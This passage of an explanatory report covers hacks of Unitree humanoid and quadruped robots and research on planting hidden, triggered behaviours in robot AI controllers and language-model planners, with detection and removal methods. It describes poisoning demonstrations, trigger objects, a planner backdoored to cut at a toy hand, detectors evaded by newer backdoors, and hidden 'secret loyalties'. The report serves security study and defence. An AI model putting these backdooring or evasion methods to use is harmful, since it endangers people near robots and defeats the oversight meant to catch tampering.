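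The Bluetooth attack depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which supplied the secret key that the owner's phone needed to configure the robot. The service checked that the requester had an account, but not that the account owned the robot. Anyone near a G1 EDU could therefore obtain its key. Laflamme then used a flaw in the robot's software to gain root access.

He showed that a robot he had taken over could attack another in the same way. The test used two robots in one room, while the cloud service still had its flaw. The test proves that the attack can spread, but one pair of robots cannot give a success rate or show how far an infection would travel through a warehouse. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) says that any G1 within Bluetooth range was open to attack. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) is more cautious,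 because Unitree lists the G1 and G1 EDU as separate models and nobody has confirmed the new flaws in its other robots.

Unitree handled this report much better than the one about UniPwn. It fixed the missing ownership check in its cloud service between 1 July and 6 August and paid Laflamme $5,000. An attacker now needs an account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier, and Laflamme says the fix stops the spread he demonstrated. Unitree could fix the problem for every robot at once because the check belonged on its own servers.

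The flaws in the robots' firmware are slower to fix. Хакер reported in early September that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not said which public version included the patches. Owners of a G1 EDU therefore could not tell from its version number whether it was safe.

| Robot | Access needed | Control shown or claimed | Robots affected | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
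| ABB arm, 2017 | Network connection; no valid password | Complete control of the robot's controller | Devices of the same model shared built-in passwords | Patched or mitigated |
| Go1, 2025 | Digital key for the remote-access service | Complete remote control | Service installed on all three versions | Cancelled the key in two days |
| Go2, B2, G1 and H1 (UniPwn), 2025 | Bluetooth range | Root access; published code only restarts the robot | Four models with common firmware | Stopped replying, then announced fixes |
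| G1 cloud flaw, talk to CCC | Internet connection | Takeover, by the speakers' account | Any G1 online, by the speakers' account | Not stated in the abstract |
| G1 EDU network flaw, 2026 | Same network as the robot | Root access | Reproduced on firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 | $1,000 reward; fixed version unconfirmed |
| G1 EDU Bluetooth flaw, 2026 | Bluetooth range and any Unitree account | Root access; spread between two robots | Reproduced on firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 | Cloud corrected; $4,000 reward; fixed version unconfirmed |

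### Taking over a robot and altering its controller

Suppose an intruder has root access to a delivery robot and wants it to pass dangerously close to people. The easiest way to do this is to steer it. The intruder chooses where the robot goes, while the learned controller still keeps it upright and turns each command into joint movements. Steering doesn't change the controller, and the danger ends when the intruder loses access, unless they have left a program behind.

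The intruder could also bypass the controller and send commands straight to the motors, or replace the controller's weights file. Root access normally allows both. Direct motor commands are enough to make a humanoid fall, but they are a poor way to make it walk because the intruder's program would have to keep it balanced. A replacement file would stay on the robot after the intruder had gone, but it would have to suit that robot's sensors, joints and motors, or the change would be obvious as soon as the robot tried to walk.

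To alter what the controller has learned, the intruder would need a copy of the weights and a way to train them further. The firmware that researchers copied from the Go2 might contain the weights in a usable form, but it would not contain the maker's simulator, demonstrations or tests, which a developer already has. Without those, an outsider would struggle to predict how the altered robot would move, or whether it would still pass its owner's checks.

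The takeovers came close to giving an outsider a developer's control in two places. Qu, Xu and Xiao, in their abstract for CCC, say that they modified Unitree's software to unlock movements that the company forbids on its consumer models. Removing that restriction is closer to raising a speed limit than to retraining a controller. Laflamme, whom Paganini quotes, lists things that an intruder "could" do to a G1, such as swapping its onboard AI models, tampering with its movement logic and disabling collision detection, but he does not report having tried them. The type of network he names is used mainly to recognise images, but a robot that misjudges what it sees may move badly even if its movement controller is intact.

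The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to hurt a person or wreck a machine today, because a humanoid weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) can do either under direct command. It matters more to someone who wants the harm to look like an ordinary fault, or to reach robots that nobody has built yet. A change made on one robot stays there unless the intruder copies it to others, but changing the weights on the maker's servers would affect every robot that received the next version, with the company's approval. None of these intrusions reached the place where a maker trains and stores its controllers.

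### From the laboratory to the field

Researchers produced the results above on robots they had bought or borrowed. Public records of the flaws are mostly consistent with this. In spring 2025 OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) listed exploitation of the Go1 flaw as a proof of concept, meaning that someone had demonstrated it. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) lists the newer Bluetooth flaw as not being in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

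The title of security company Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert* implies that attackers are already using the August flaws. The Hacker News, Хакер and Paganini covered the same disclosure and describe only Laflamme's own tests, so the claim carries little weight without a documented incident.

An attack's absence from a catalogue is also weak evidence that it didn't happen, because someone has to notice an attack before anyone can list it, and at Maroochy that took weeks. Makris warned that an intruder with root access could stop a Unitree robot from accepting new firmware without its owner knowing. He was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2. He told IEEE Spectrum that he and Finisterre had tried to warn the force before publishing UniPwn, but that it ignored them.

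## Can a hidden behaviour be trained into a robot?

Since 2025, researchers have trained hidden behaviours into the controllers of robot arms, both in simulation and on real machines. Unlike the intruders who took over Unitree's robots, they gave themselves part of a developer's access and used it to change what a controller had learned. Some altered the recordings that a controller learns from, some ran the training themselves, and one team tampered with a base model as if it were about to be released. This access matters as much as the success rates because it determines who else could carry out such attacks.

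### What a backdoor has to do

Call the original controller f and the altered one f′. Zhou and colleagues, whose planted behaviour survived users' fine-tuning, define a backdoor by how f′ responds to two kinds of input:

f′(x) ≈ f(x) for every ordinary input x

f′(x*) = y* for every input x* that contains the trigger

Here y* is the action the attacker wants. The first condition lets the altered controller pass its tests, and the second causes the harm. Zhou and colleagues also require the harmful response to persist after a user trains the model further on clean data.

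An attacker can choose among very different hidden behaviours. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives three examples on a simulated arm that has to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. One backdoor makes the arm move away from the objects, and another makes it open its gripper partway through the job. An onlooker might take either for ordinary clumsiness. The third makes the arm pick up and carry a "toxic box" instead, which looks like competent work on the wrong task.

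### Why training allows it

Training adjusts a controller's weights to reduce its error on a set of examples. If someone has slipped poisoned examples into the set, the quantity that training reduces has two parts, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, write it:

total error = error on ordinary examples + error on poisoned examples

The algorithm has no information about which examples the owner wanted, so it reduces both.

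If the poisoned recordings showed the same scenes as the ordinary ones but with different movements, the model could not match both. It would mostly learn the ordinary movements, because there are more recordings of them. A trigger, such as a mug that appears only in the poisoned scenes, removes this conflict. The model can learn one response for scenes with the mug and another for scenes without it, and a model with billions of weights has plenty of capacity for both. Tests without the mug measure only how the controller handles ordinary scenes, so it can do well on them whatever it has learned about the mug.

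Poisoned examples do not always succeed in training in the hidden behaviour. When they are rare, ordinary examples dominate the training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, compared the weight changes that each kind of example would produce during conventional training and found that the two conflicted 68% of the time. An attacker with few poisoned examples therefore has to keep the ordinary ones from overriding their effect.

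Earlier researchers had planted backdoors in controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti and colleagues (2020) found that altering as little as 0.025% of the training data could be enough. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) also altered the recorded rewards, so that the attacker's chosen action appeared to earn the highest reward whenever the trigger was present. Both teams worked with games and other simulations rather than real robots. But most walking controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, whereas the newer studies all concern robot arms.

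### Poisoned demonstrations

A remote operator or a contributor to a shared dataset can add recordings but usually cannot control the training. Li and colleagues come closest to testing what such a person could do. They altered 4% of a set of demonstrations, giving each an extra object in the scene, an extra word in the instruction and a different sequence of movements. They then trained three VLAs on the mixture, using the ordinary training objective.

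The simulated tests used LIBERO, a popular collection of tabletop tasks in four groups of ten. A trial counted as a success for the attacker only if the arm carried out the whole chosen sequence. The average success rate was 58.4%. It was 75% for OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, 52% for SpatialVLA and 48% for π0-fast, a variant of π0. Elsewhere the paper gives 43% for π0-fast.

The tasks mattered even more than the model. The arms carried out the chosen sequence in 81.5% of trials in the task group that varies the objects, but in only 28% in LIBERO-10, where the tasks are more diverse and each has few demonstrations. Li and colleagues think their poisoned recordings covered too little of that variety. An attacker who has seen only part of a robot's work would have the same difficulty.

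For the test on a physical robot, the team recorded their own demonstrations on a Franka arm, a common research robot, and trained two altered versions of π0-fast. The arm's ordinary task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When the trigger was present, one version was supposed to drop a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin, and the other to put the chicken on the plate. On average, the arm performed the attacker's task in 50% of trials and its ordinary task in 60%. The arm's limited skill probably explains a good part of the hidden tasks' failure rate, since it often failed at its ordinary task too.

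An attack can work far more often in simulation than on a real robot. Li and colleagues also tested TabVLA, a backdoor that four of the team had designed earlier to make the gripper open and stay open. With a visual trigger, it worked in 94% of simulated trials on π0-fast, but in 20% of trials on the real arm with the same model.

Adding more poisoned data did not reliably make the attack more successful. Raising the poisoned share from 4% to 10% increased the attack's success rate from 52% to 63% on SpatialVLA, but barely changed it on OpenVLA and slightly lowered it on π0-fast. In a small dataset, 4% is also a small number of recordings, such as 20 of the 500 demonstrations in one LIBERO group.

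Research on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

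If robot models followed the same pattern, so that a fixed number of poisoned episodes was enough regardless of dataset size, shared datasets would become more exposed as they grew. Poisoning 1% of SmolVLA's 22,900 community-recorded episodes would take 229 episodes, or about five datasets of average size, which is a lot for one contributor to supply unnoticed. If about 20 episodes were always enough, they would fit into one dataset. But the robot studies here poisoned a set percentage of the data and did not test whether a fixed number is enough as the data grow. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than picking up an object and placing it somewhere, so the figure of 250 does not carry over directly to robots.

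### Control of the training run

An engineer who runs the training can both add examples and change how the model learns from them. *BadVLA* (2025) presents itself as the first study of backdoors in VLAs. It assumes an attacker who has a full copy of the model and controls its training, such as a contractor that trains models for customers who can't afford to do it themselves.

The attack targets the part of the model that processes camera images. In an untampered model, adding the trigger to a scene hardly changes that part's output. The outputs with and without the trigger have a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After the attack, the similarity is 0.21. The rest of the model learns only from ordinary scenes, so it can't respond sensibly to the unfamiliar output that the trigger produces. The arm typically starts in the right direction, then drifts off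 course and misses its grasp.

With a red mug as the trigger, the altered OpenVLA models completed 95% to 100% of their tasks when the mug was absent. When it was in view, they completed none in three of the LIBERO groups and 5% in the fourth. These tests were all in simulation. A separate team, Li and colleagues, rebuilt the attack on three VLAs and found average failure rates of at least 98% on each.

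Huang and colleagues tried to do something harder, which was to make the arm finish a task of the attacker's choosing, under an unchanged instruction, after training on very little poisoned data. They replaced five of the 500 demonstrations (1%) in one LIBERO group with recordings in which the arm ignores the instruction, picks up the trigger object and sets it down on a plate.

One altered model performed the hidden task in 86.4% of trials with the trigger present and still completed 95.2% of its ordinary tasks when the trigger was absent. Across four vision-language-action models (VLAs) and all four task groups, the average success rate for the hidden task was 78.2%. Li and colleagues' attack averaged only 15.5% when Huang and colleagues ran it with the same proportion of poisoned data (1%).

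The team also recorded how far each attempt got. In two of the models, the arm nearly always approached the trigger object, even under the older attacks, but often failed to complete the hidden task. In one model, half of all trials of an attack called GoBA failed after the arm lifted the object but before it released it. A robot with a poorly trained backdoor can therefore look like one that is bad at its job, and a saboteur who wanted a precise action would need many practice runs.

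Huang and colleagues controlled the training as well as the recordings, so the 1% figure doesn't show what a data worker could achieve with five recordings. They also used a copy of the model to adjust the trigger object's appearance until the model responded to it strongly. With an unadjusted object, the success rate on the same LIBERO group fell from 86.4% to 20.4%. With the adjusted object and more conventional training on mixed data, it was 68.8%. The team ran that training too, so the result is only weak evidence of what the recordings might do in someone else's training run.

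Their real robot was a small six-jointed arm running π0.5, a later version of π0. For each of four tasks, they recorded 200 ordinary demonstrations and two poisoned ones. They then gave the arm its normal instructions with an extra blue cup on the table. The arm put the cup on a white plate, as the attacker wanted, in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%). With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The arm failed at its instructed task in 72 of the 80 trials.

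Without the cup, the altered controller completed 48 of 80 ordinary trials and an untampered one completed 50, a difference too small to reveal the tampering. The hidden task was also sometimes easier than the real one. In a job that required two movements in a row, the untampered arm succeeded in 35% of trials, while the altered arm carried out the attacker's single movement in 70%.

Huang and colleagues did not test the backdoor in new surroundings or with new arrangements of objects. A robot in a customer's warehouse would encounter both, and nobody knows how well a behaviour learned from two recordings would work there.

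### A tampered planner

Some robots use a language model as a planner, which turns a request into steps for other software to carry out. In an example from Popular Science, someone asks a robot to bring an apple to a cutting board and cut it. The planner breaks this into finding the apple, putting it on the board, finding the knife, grabbing it and cutting the apple.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a robot planner that uses a language model, without altering the language model. Companies often leave that model unchanged on a central server and train a small add-on that adapts it to one kind of robot. The attacker in this study either supplies the add-on's training data or trains it.

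The team tested seven language models. When a request contained a trigger word, the planner wrote the harmful steps 97.3% to 100% of the time, and it responded correctly to at least 99.4% of ordinary requests. These figures cover only written plans. The team also ran a physical demonstration using an arm on a wheeled base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger word, the robot put the apple on a board, picked up the knife and cut at the hand. This shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but the paper gives no success rate for physical execution.

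A badly planted backdoor is easy to find. When the team trained a planner with ten hand-picked trigger words, unrelated words also set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method of choosing the words reduced this to 2.5%. An insider without specialist knowledge might well pick the words by hand, creating a backdoor that a few days of normal use would expose.

Al Nahian and colleagues also argue that the attack leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged, and their averages support this. With the language model Llama-2-7B, plans for six household tasks succeeded 68.8% of the time before the attack and 70.7% after it. But success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, and success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A tester who compared the two versions task by task would have seen that something had changed, but would not have learned the cause.

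A planner also differs from a controller that outputs joint angles because people can read its plans. Software can therefore check a plan for a step such as "cut hand" before the robot moves. PROTEA, a safeguard from the same research group, is based on this idea.

### A base model altered before release

Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls a base model before its release but never sees the users' data and cannot change the model afterwards. The users then fine-tune it on clean recordings of their own tasks. This changes the model's weights, so it might erase a planted behaviour.

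Researchers fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's joint positions and produce its actions. A behaviour planted in the image and language parts could therefore survive fine-tuning.

The team confirmed this explanation by planting the same behaviour in different parts of the model. After clean fine-tuning of OpenVLA, the average attack success rate on LIBERO was 95.3% when the team had altered only the stable parts, 42.2% when it had altered the whole model, and 10.8% when it had altered only the parts that fine-tuning changes most.

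These percentages come from a formula that first appeared in *BadVLA*. It combines four measurements of how often a robot completes its task:

attack success rate = (1 − altered model with trigger ÷ normal model with trigger) × (altered model without trigger ÷ normal model without trigger)

In the LIBERO-Spatial group, the altered model completed 2.0% of its tasks with the trigger and 95.6% without it. The normal model completed 96.2% and 96.9%:

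(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 0.979 × 0.987 = 96.6%

The first factor is high when the trigger makes the robot fail at its task. The second lowers the score if the altered model does worse at ordinary tasks, because users might notice.

The formula counts how often the arm fails at the user's task, but not how often it performs an action the attacker chose, even though Zhou and colleagues trained their model on demonstrations of one. A robot that freezes gets the same score as one that swings at a bystander. Huang and colleagues measured both rates, and in one set of tests GoBA made the arm fail at its instructed task in 94.2% of trials but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6%.

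The formula also makes the results on the real arm look stronger than they are. Zhou and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 79.8% on a Franka arm after clean fine-tuning. But the untampered model completed only 29.3% of its tasks on that arm. In the hardest task, which was to put an object in a box, it succeeded 18% of the time. The altered model also managed 18% without the trigger, and 2% with it:

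(1 − 2/18) × (18/18) = 88.9%

The trigger thus made a difference in 16 attempts out of 100, and the arm would have failed in 82 without it. The effect is real, but a robot this unreliable would not have stayed in use long enough for anyone to trigger the backdoor. The evidence from simulation is better, because the untampered OpenVLA completed over 95% of its tasks there.

The paper's abstract gives a lower average for simulation, 91.0%, which matches the mean of three sets of tests, on OpenVLA (95.3%), π0.5 (85.9%) and SpatialVLA (91.7%). The SpatialVLA result is especially relevant to users because the team fine-tuned that model on a different dataset from the one they had used to plant the behaviour.

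Zhou and colleagues also tested the BadVLA attack after clean fine-tuning. Its success rate fell to 31.7% on LIBERO with OpenVLA, and it was 36.6% on the real arm. *BadVLA* itself, however, reports an average success rate above 90% after its developers fine-tuned their altered models on other LIBERO tasks. The two teams planted the behaviour at different stages and fine-tuned in different ways, which may explain the gap, but neither paper shows whether it does. Zhou and colleagues also had a reason to show that the older attack weakens, since their own method is meant to replace it.

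Huang and colleagues' results support the view that backdoors are hard to remove through further training. They fine-tuned one of their altered models on clean data for 5,000 steps, and the success rate of the hidden task fell from 86.4% to 73.4%. Ordinary performance also fell by 5 percentage points, so some of the drop in the hidden task was probably due to a general loss of skill.

### Who could do this at a robot company

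The table lists the robot studies in order of the attacker's assumed access, from least to most. The percentages measure different things, so a higher number does not mean a more dangerous attack.

| Study | Access assumed | Planted behaviour | Simulation or text tests | Real robot | Who has similar access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4% of recordings, with ordinary training | A chosen sequence of movements | Completed in 58.4% of trials | Completed in 50% | Remote operators, data staff, contributors to shared datasets |
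| Al Nahian and colleagues | Data for a planner's add-on, or its training | Harmful steps in a plan | Written in 97.3% to 100% of plans | One demonstration | An engineer or contractor who adapts planners |
| *BadVLA* | Full copy of the model and control of its training | Failure at the task | Attack success rate of 96% to 98% | None | A machine-learning engineer or training contractor |
| Huang and colleagues | The same, with 1% of recordings poisoned | A chosen task | Completed in 78.2% of trials | Completed in 46 of 80 | A machine-learning engineer |
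| Zhou and colleagues | Full control of a base model before release | Failure at the task | Attack success rate of 95.3% after users' fine-tuning (OpenVLA) | 79.8% by the same formula | A few staff at the model's supplier |

The machine-learning engineer is the most realistic attacker of these. An outsider is unlikely to have full access to a model and its training, but an engineer who fine-tunes controllers needs it to do the job. In a small company, the same person may record demonstrations, write the training code and choose which version to keep. Huang and colleagues gave themselves no more access than this.

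A remote operator is in a weaker position. The operator can slip in recordings, but somebody else decides which ones to keep and how long to train. The length of training matters because Li and colleagues found that the hidden behaviour grew stronger up to a point and then began to fade, and they picked the length that suited the attack. The poisoning is also visible to anyone who watches the recordings. In Huang and colleagues' examples, an arm that should be moving a bowl picks up a cup. But it may be that nobody watches all 500 recordings, and five such episodes could pass for an operator's mistakes.

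Someone at a base model's supplier could affect the most robots, since many companies may build on the same model. But Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker with sole control of the weights just before release. At a large supplier, one employee would probably have to get an unexplained change past colleagues who compare versions and rerun the tests. None of these experiments included such colleagues, or anyone else who read the training code or questioned a result.

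A chief executive would find it harder to order a backdoor than a cut in a reward weight, because an engineer might make the cut in good faith. Teaching a robot to ignore its instructions when a blue cup appears has no business purpose, and the engineer who did the work would almost certainly understand what it was for. The executive would therefore need a willing engineer, or enough power to make a reluctant one comply.

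An insider would also have to choose a trigger. An everyday object such as a mug might appear during testing and reveal the backdoor, or activate it in front of the wrong people. A rare object avoids this, but somebody has to bring it to the robot. The saboteurs studied by Keeney and colleagues mostly used simple methods, and an engineer who only wanted to damage the company would have easier ways to do it. A backdoor mainly suits someone who can wait and who wants to choose when and where a robot misbehaves.

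## Can a planted behaviour be found before the robot is used?

A planted behaviour can sometimes be found before the robot is used. Detectors have separated backdoored models from clean ones fairly well when the models were image classifiers or small simulated agents. There is much less evidence that they work on large robot controllers, and ordinary testing will probably miss a trigger that the testers don't know about.

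### The odds of meeting a trigger

Suppose a trigger is present in a fraction p of the scenes that testers use. If the tests are independent, the chance that N of them include the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1/10,000 and N = 1,000, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. The testers would need about 30,000 tests to raise it to 95%.

A test that meets the trigger may still not reveal the backdoor. The backdoors that researchers planted in real arms worked in roughly half of trials, so the chance of seeing one act in 1,000 tests would be nearer 5%. The tester would also have to notice it. The untampered arm in Huang and colleagues' experiment failed 30 of its 80 ordinary trials. At that rate, 1,000 tests would produce about 375 failures, and one more would not stand out. A tester who watched the arm might well notice it moving a cup that nobody had mentioned, but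 a missed grasp would look like an ordinary failure.

Simulation lets a team run many tests quickly. The Booster T1's developers ran 4,096 simulated worlds at once, so 30,000 short tests would take them eight batches. This helps if the trigger is something the simulator already varies, such as the friction of the floor. If the trigger is a mug that nobody has put into the simulator, the tests will never include it, however many the team runs. Testers can add objects, but they would be guessing among countless shapes, colours, words and combinations. An insider who helped build the test scenes would know which triggers the tests cover and could avoid them.

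A trigger can also be an unusual arrangement of ordinary things. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that learned to cross a grid without touching squares of lava. When five lava squares in view formed a cross, a backdoored agent walked into one of them. The simulator placed lava at random, and the cross rarely appeared by chance. In a warehouse, the trigger might be a particular arrangement of pallets.

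### Reconstructing the trigger

The grid world came from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams wrote software that inspects a finished model and estimates how likely it is to contain a backdoor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran the software on models the teams had never seen. The programme produced 19,264 models for this work, about half of them with backdoors.

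Its main measure of success is AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Detection and false-alarm rates are different measures, because they depend on how high a score the user requires before raising an alarm.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. The software starts with clean inputs, calculates how each small change to them would alter the model's output, and uses this to search for a change that switches the answer. A small patch that switches the answer on many different images may be a trigger. In four rounds of image classification in 2020 and 2021, the best scores were between 0.91 and 0.93.

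The search takes longer when a model has more possible outputs. An object detector draws many boxes on an image and labels each one, and existing software needed about 50 hours to check one model in a round that allowed 10 minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early. A robot controller would probably be even harder to check, because it outputs a sequence of movements and the tester doesn't know which movement the saboteur wanted.

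False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. The search can then find a patch that changes the classifier's answer even though nobody planted it. Badly trained models also caused false alarms, so NIST tried to make its test models as accurate as possible. Robot controllers make far more mistakes than a good image classifier, so false alarms would presumably be more common with them.

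A saboteur who knows about this kind of search can also prepare for it. One of the programme's teams developed a way to train backdoors that the search fails to find.

### Examining the weights

Other detectors calculate simple statistics for each layer of the model, such as the largest, smallest and average weight, without searching for a trigger. A second, much smaller model then learns from labelled examples which patterns in these statistics are associated with a backdoor.

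A detector can also measure how a model responds to ordinary inputs. For the grid-world agents, one team calculated how much a small change in each part of the scene would alter the agent's choice of action. Lava ahead counted against moving forward in a clean agent but not in a backdoored one, even with no trigger present. This method scored 0.99 on the first grid world and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on a second one with randomly placed lava. A robot company could try a similar test of whether a person in the robot's path makes the controller less likely to keep driving.

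The table gives the AUC for several kinds of model. The third method subtracts a reference model's weights and uses the individual results instead of summary statistics. The programme also lists scores of 1.00 for both grid worlds under trigger reconstruction, but the table shows dashes there because these scores apparently came from the method just described, which does not reconstruct a trigger. The other dashes mark combinations with no score in the programme's results tables for these methods.

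| Models | Reconstructing triggers, best team | Weight statistics, best team | Weights minus a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Question-answering models, 2023 | – | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Grid-world agents, first set | – | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Grid-world agents, random lava | – | 0.95 | 0.89 |
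| Large language models, 2024 | 1.00 | – | – |

The perfect score for language models came from a test set of only 12 models, and their backdoors were easy to find because they produced a fixed response to a fixed phrase.

The grid-world scores are more relevant to robots because those agents learned by reinforcement learning, as most walking controllers do. But the agents were very small. They averaged about 0.3 megabytes in the first set and about 70 in the second, while a VLA with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis gets much worse as models grow, since a large model has more places to hide a small change. The detectors also learned from 238 labelled agents in the first grid world and 222 in the second. A company could perhaps train hundreds of clean and backdoored copies of a small walking controller to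 build such a detector, but doing so with a VLA would be extremely expensive.

The closest TrojAI came to a robot was a simulated vehicle that used a laser scanner to drive to a green target and avoid a red obstacle. When other objects moving around the vehicle flanked or followed it in a certain way, a backdoored version headed for the obstacle instead. The programme made 240 models for this task, but the tables that compare detection methods include only the grid worlds. None of TrojAI's model sets contained a VLA.

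### Comparing a model with a trusted version

A reference model is most useful when the suspect model began as a copy of it. The tester can then subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect model's and examine only what changed. This raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 for the 2022 object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 for the question-answering models, but made no difference for the grid-world agents. The method did little better than guessing on the 2023 object detectors, with or without a reference.

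Many robot companies fine-tune a published base model, so they can compare their controller with the original. The difference between the two would contain any backdoor planted during fine-tuning, mixed in with everything the controller was supposed to learn. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the image and language parts, so a large change there would need an explanation. However, if somebody at the supplier planted a backdoor in the base model before release, both versions contain it and the comparison won't reveal it.

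### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator might prefer to clean every model, whether or not it looks suspicious. TrojAI scored such attempts with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ attack success before) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

The first factor rewards weakening the backdoor. The second lowers the score if the model also gets worse at its job.

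*Pruning* removes parts of a model to try to remove the backdoor. On image classifiers, one simple version had a fidelity of 0.52. The backdoors still worked 24% of the time, and clean models pruned the same way were only 51% accurate. Pruning this severe might therefore badly damage a robot controller that had no backdoor.

A more successful method, with a fidelity of 0.97, reduced attack success to 7% and left the clean models 98% accurate. It corrected the model's internal signals as the model processed each image, but left the backdoor in the weights. It was also trained on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and a robot company is unlikely to have a comparable set.

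Huang and colleagues found that retraining on clean data can also leave most of a backdoor in place. TrojAI's results were worse for language models than for image classifiers. After treatment with an example program from NIST, the planted behaviours worked 76% of the time, and the highest-scoring entry reduced this only to 66%. Another entry reduced the rate to 40.5%, but the treated models then scored 25% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, about the same as guessing among four answers. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem.

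### Defences for vision-language-action models

Several teams have designed or tested defences for VLAs themselves. Most of these are meant to block a backdoor while the robot is running, so they don't show an operator beforehand whether the controller has one.

Li and colleagues, who trained robot arms to carry out a chosen sequence of movements, tested defences against their own attack on OpenVLA in simulation. Adding noise to the camera images or making small random changes to the instructions had almost no effect. With either defence, the planted sequence still succeeded in 75.63% of trials. Asking a language model to judge whether an instruction contained a trigger reduced this to 54.67%.

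Two newer defences look for a small part of the camera image that has an unusually strong influence on the controller, and then hide it. *TrustVLA* (2026) works on models that are already trained. Its developers tested it against the BadVLA attack and against Zhou and colleagues' backdoor, which survives users' fine-tuning. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, also fill in the hidden area to produce an image without the trigger. Both teams report that their defence lowers the success rate of attacks and largely preserves ordinary performance. But a trigger word in the instruction would not show up as a suspicious patch in the image.

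A detector that works on known backdoors may miss newer ones. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) report that one anomaly detector's detection rate was 96% to 98% for earlier VLA backdoors but 1% to 18% for their newer ones. An insider who knew which detector their employer used and could keep adjusting a backdoor until it passed would have a further advantage.

Most of these methods also work only if the planted behaviour has a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, discuss *secret loyalties*, which are hidden dispositions to advance the interests of a particular person or group. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger, because it would pursue those interests in many situations. They think current models lack the abilities for this but may soon gain them, and they consider today's methods of auditing models significantly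 underdeveloped.

### A limit on every detector

Better detectors will not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. These are standard assumptions in cryptography, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

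The proof concerns a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier and then checks the result. In the first version, the customer can run the model on any input but cannot look inside it. A dishonest trainer can turn any model f into a backdoored model f′ by using digital signatures, the technique that also lets a machine check who approved a file. Only someone with the secret key can produce an input that sets off the backdoor. Finding one without the key would be as hard as forging a signature. For any tester with a realistic amount of computing time,

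P(tester flags f′) − P(tester flags f) ≈ 0

and the difference shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. The first term is the tester's detection rate and the second is the false-alarm rate. A tester who catches 30% of these backdoors must therefore also raise a false alarm on about 30% of the clean models they came from.

In the second version, the customer can see everything, including the weights and the training data, and still cannot detect the backdoor. This result covers a narrower family of learning methods, in which the software calculates many random features of the input and then learns how much each should count. The trainer uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

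The two results show that a skilled trainer could build an undetectable backdoor, not that every real backdoor is undetectable. A saboteur who only poisons some demonstrations is likely to leave traces of the kind that TrojAI's detectors found. The backdoor in the first result needs extra components to check signatures, and an inspector who opened the model might notice them. Reese and colleagues say that checking a model's structure against the published design is fairly easy. The second result has not been extended to the way developers train VLAs.

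A physical robot also makes sabotage harder, because a signature has to be exact and a camera image of a mug or sticker changes with the light and the angle. This protects against only some attacks, since a typed instruction could carry an exact trigger.

Later work offers a partial way round the theorem. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a simple linear rule, for which

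f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Here x is the input and r is a random number or list of numbers. Instead of x, the defender gives the model x + r and r as two separate inputs. Each looks random, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect, and subtracting the second answer from the first gives the right result. This works only if the defender knows that the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody knows of one for picking up a cup.

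### What a pass is worth

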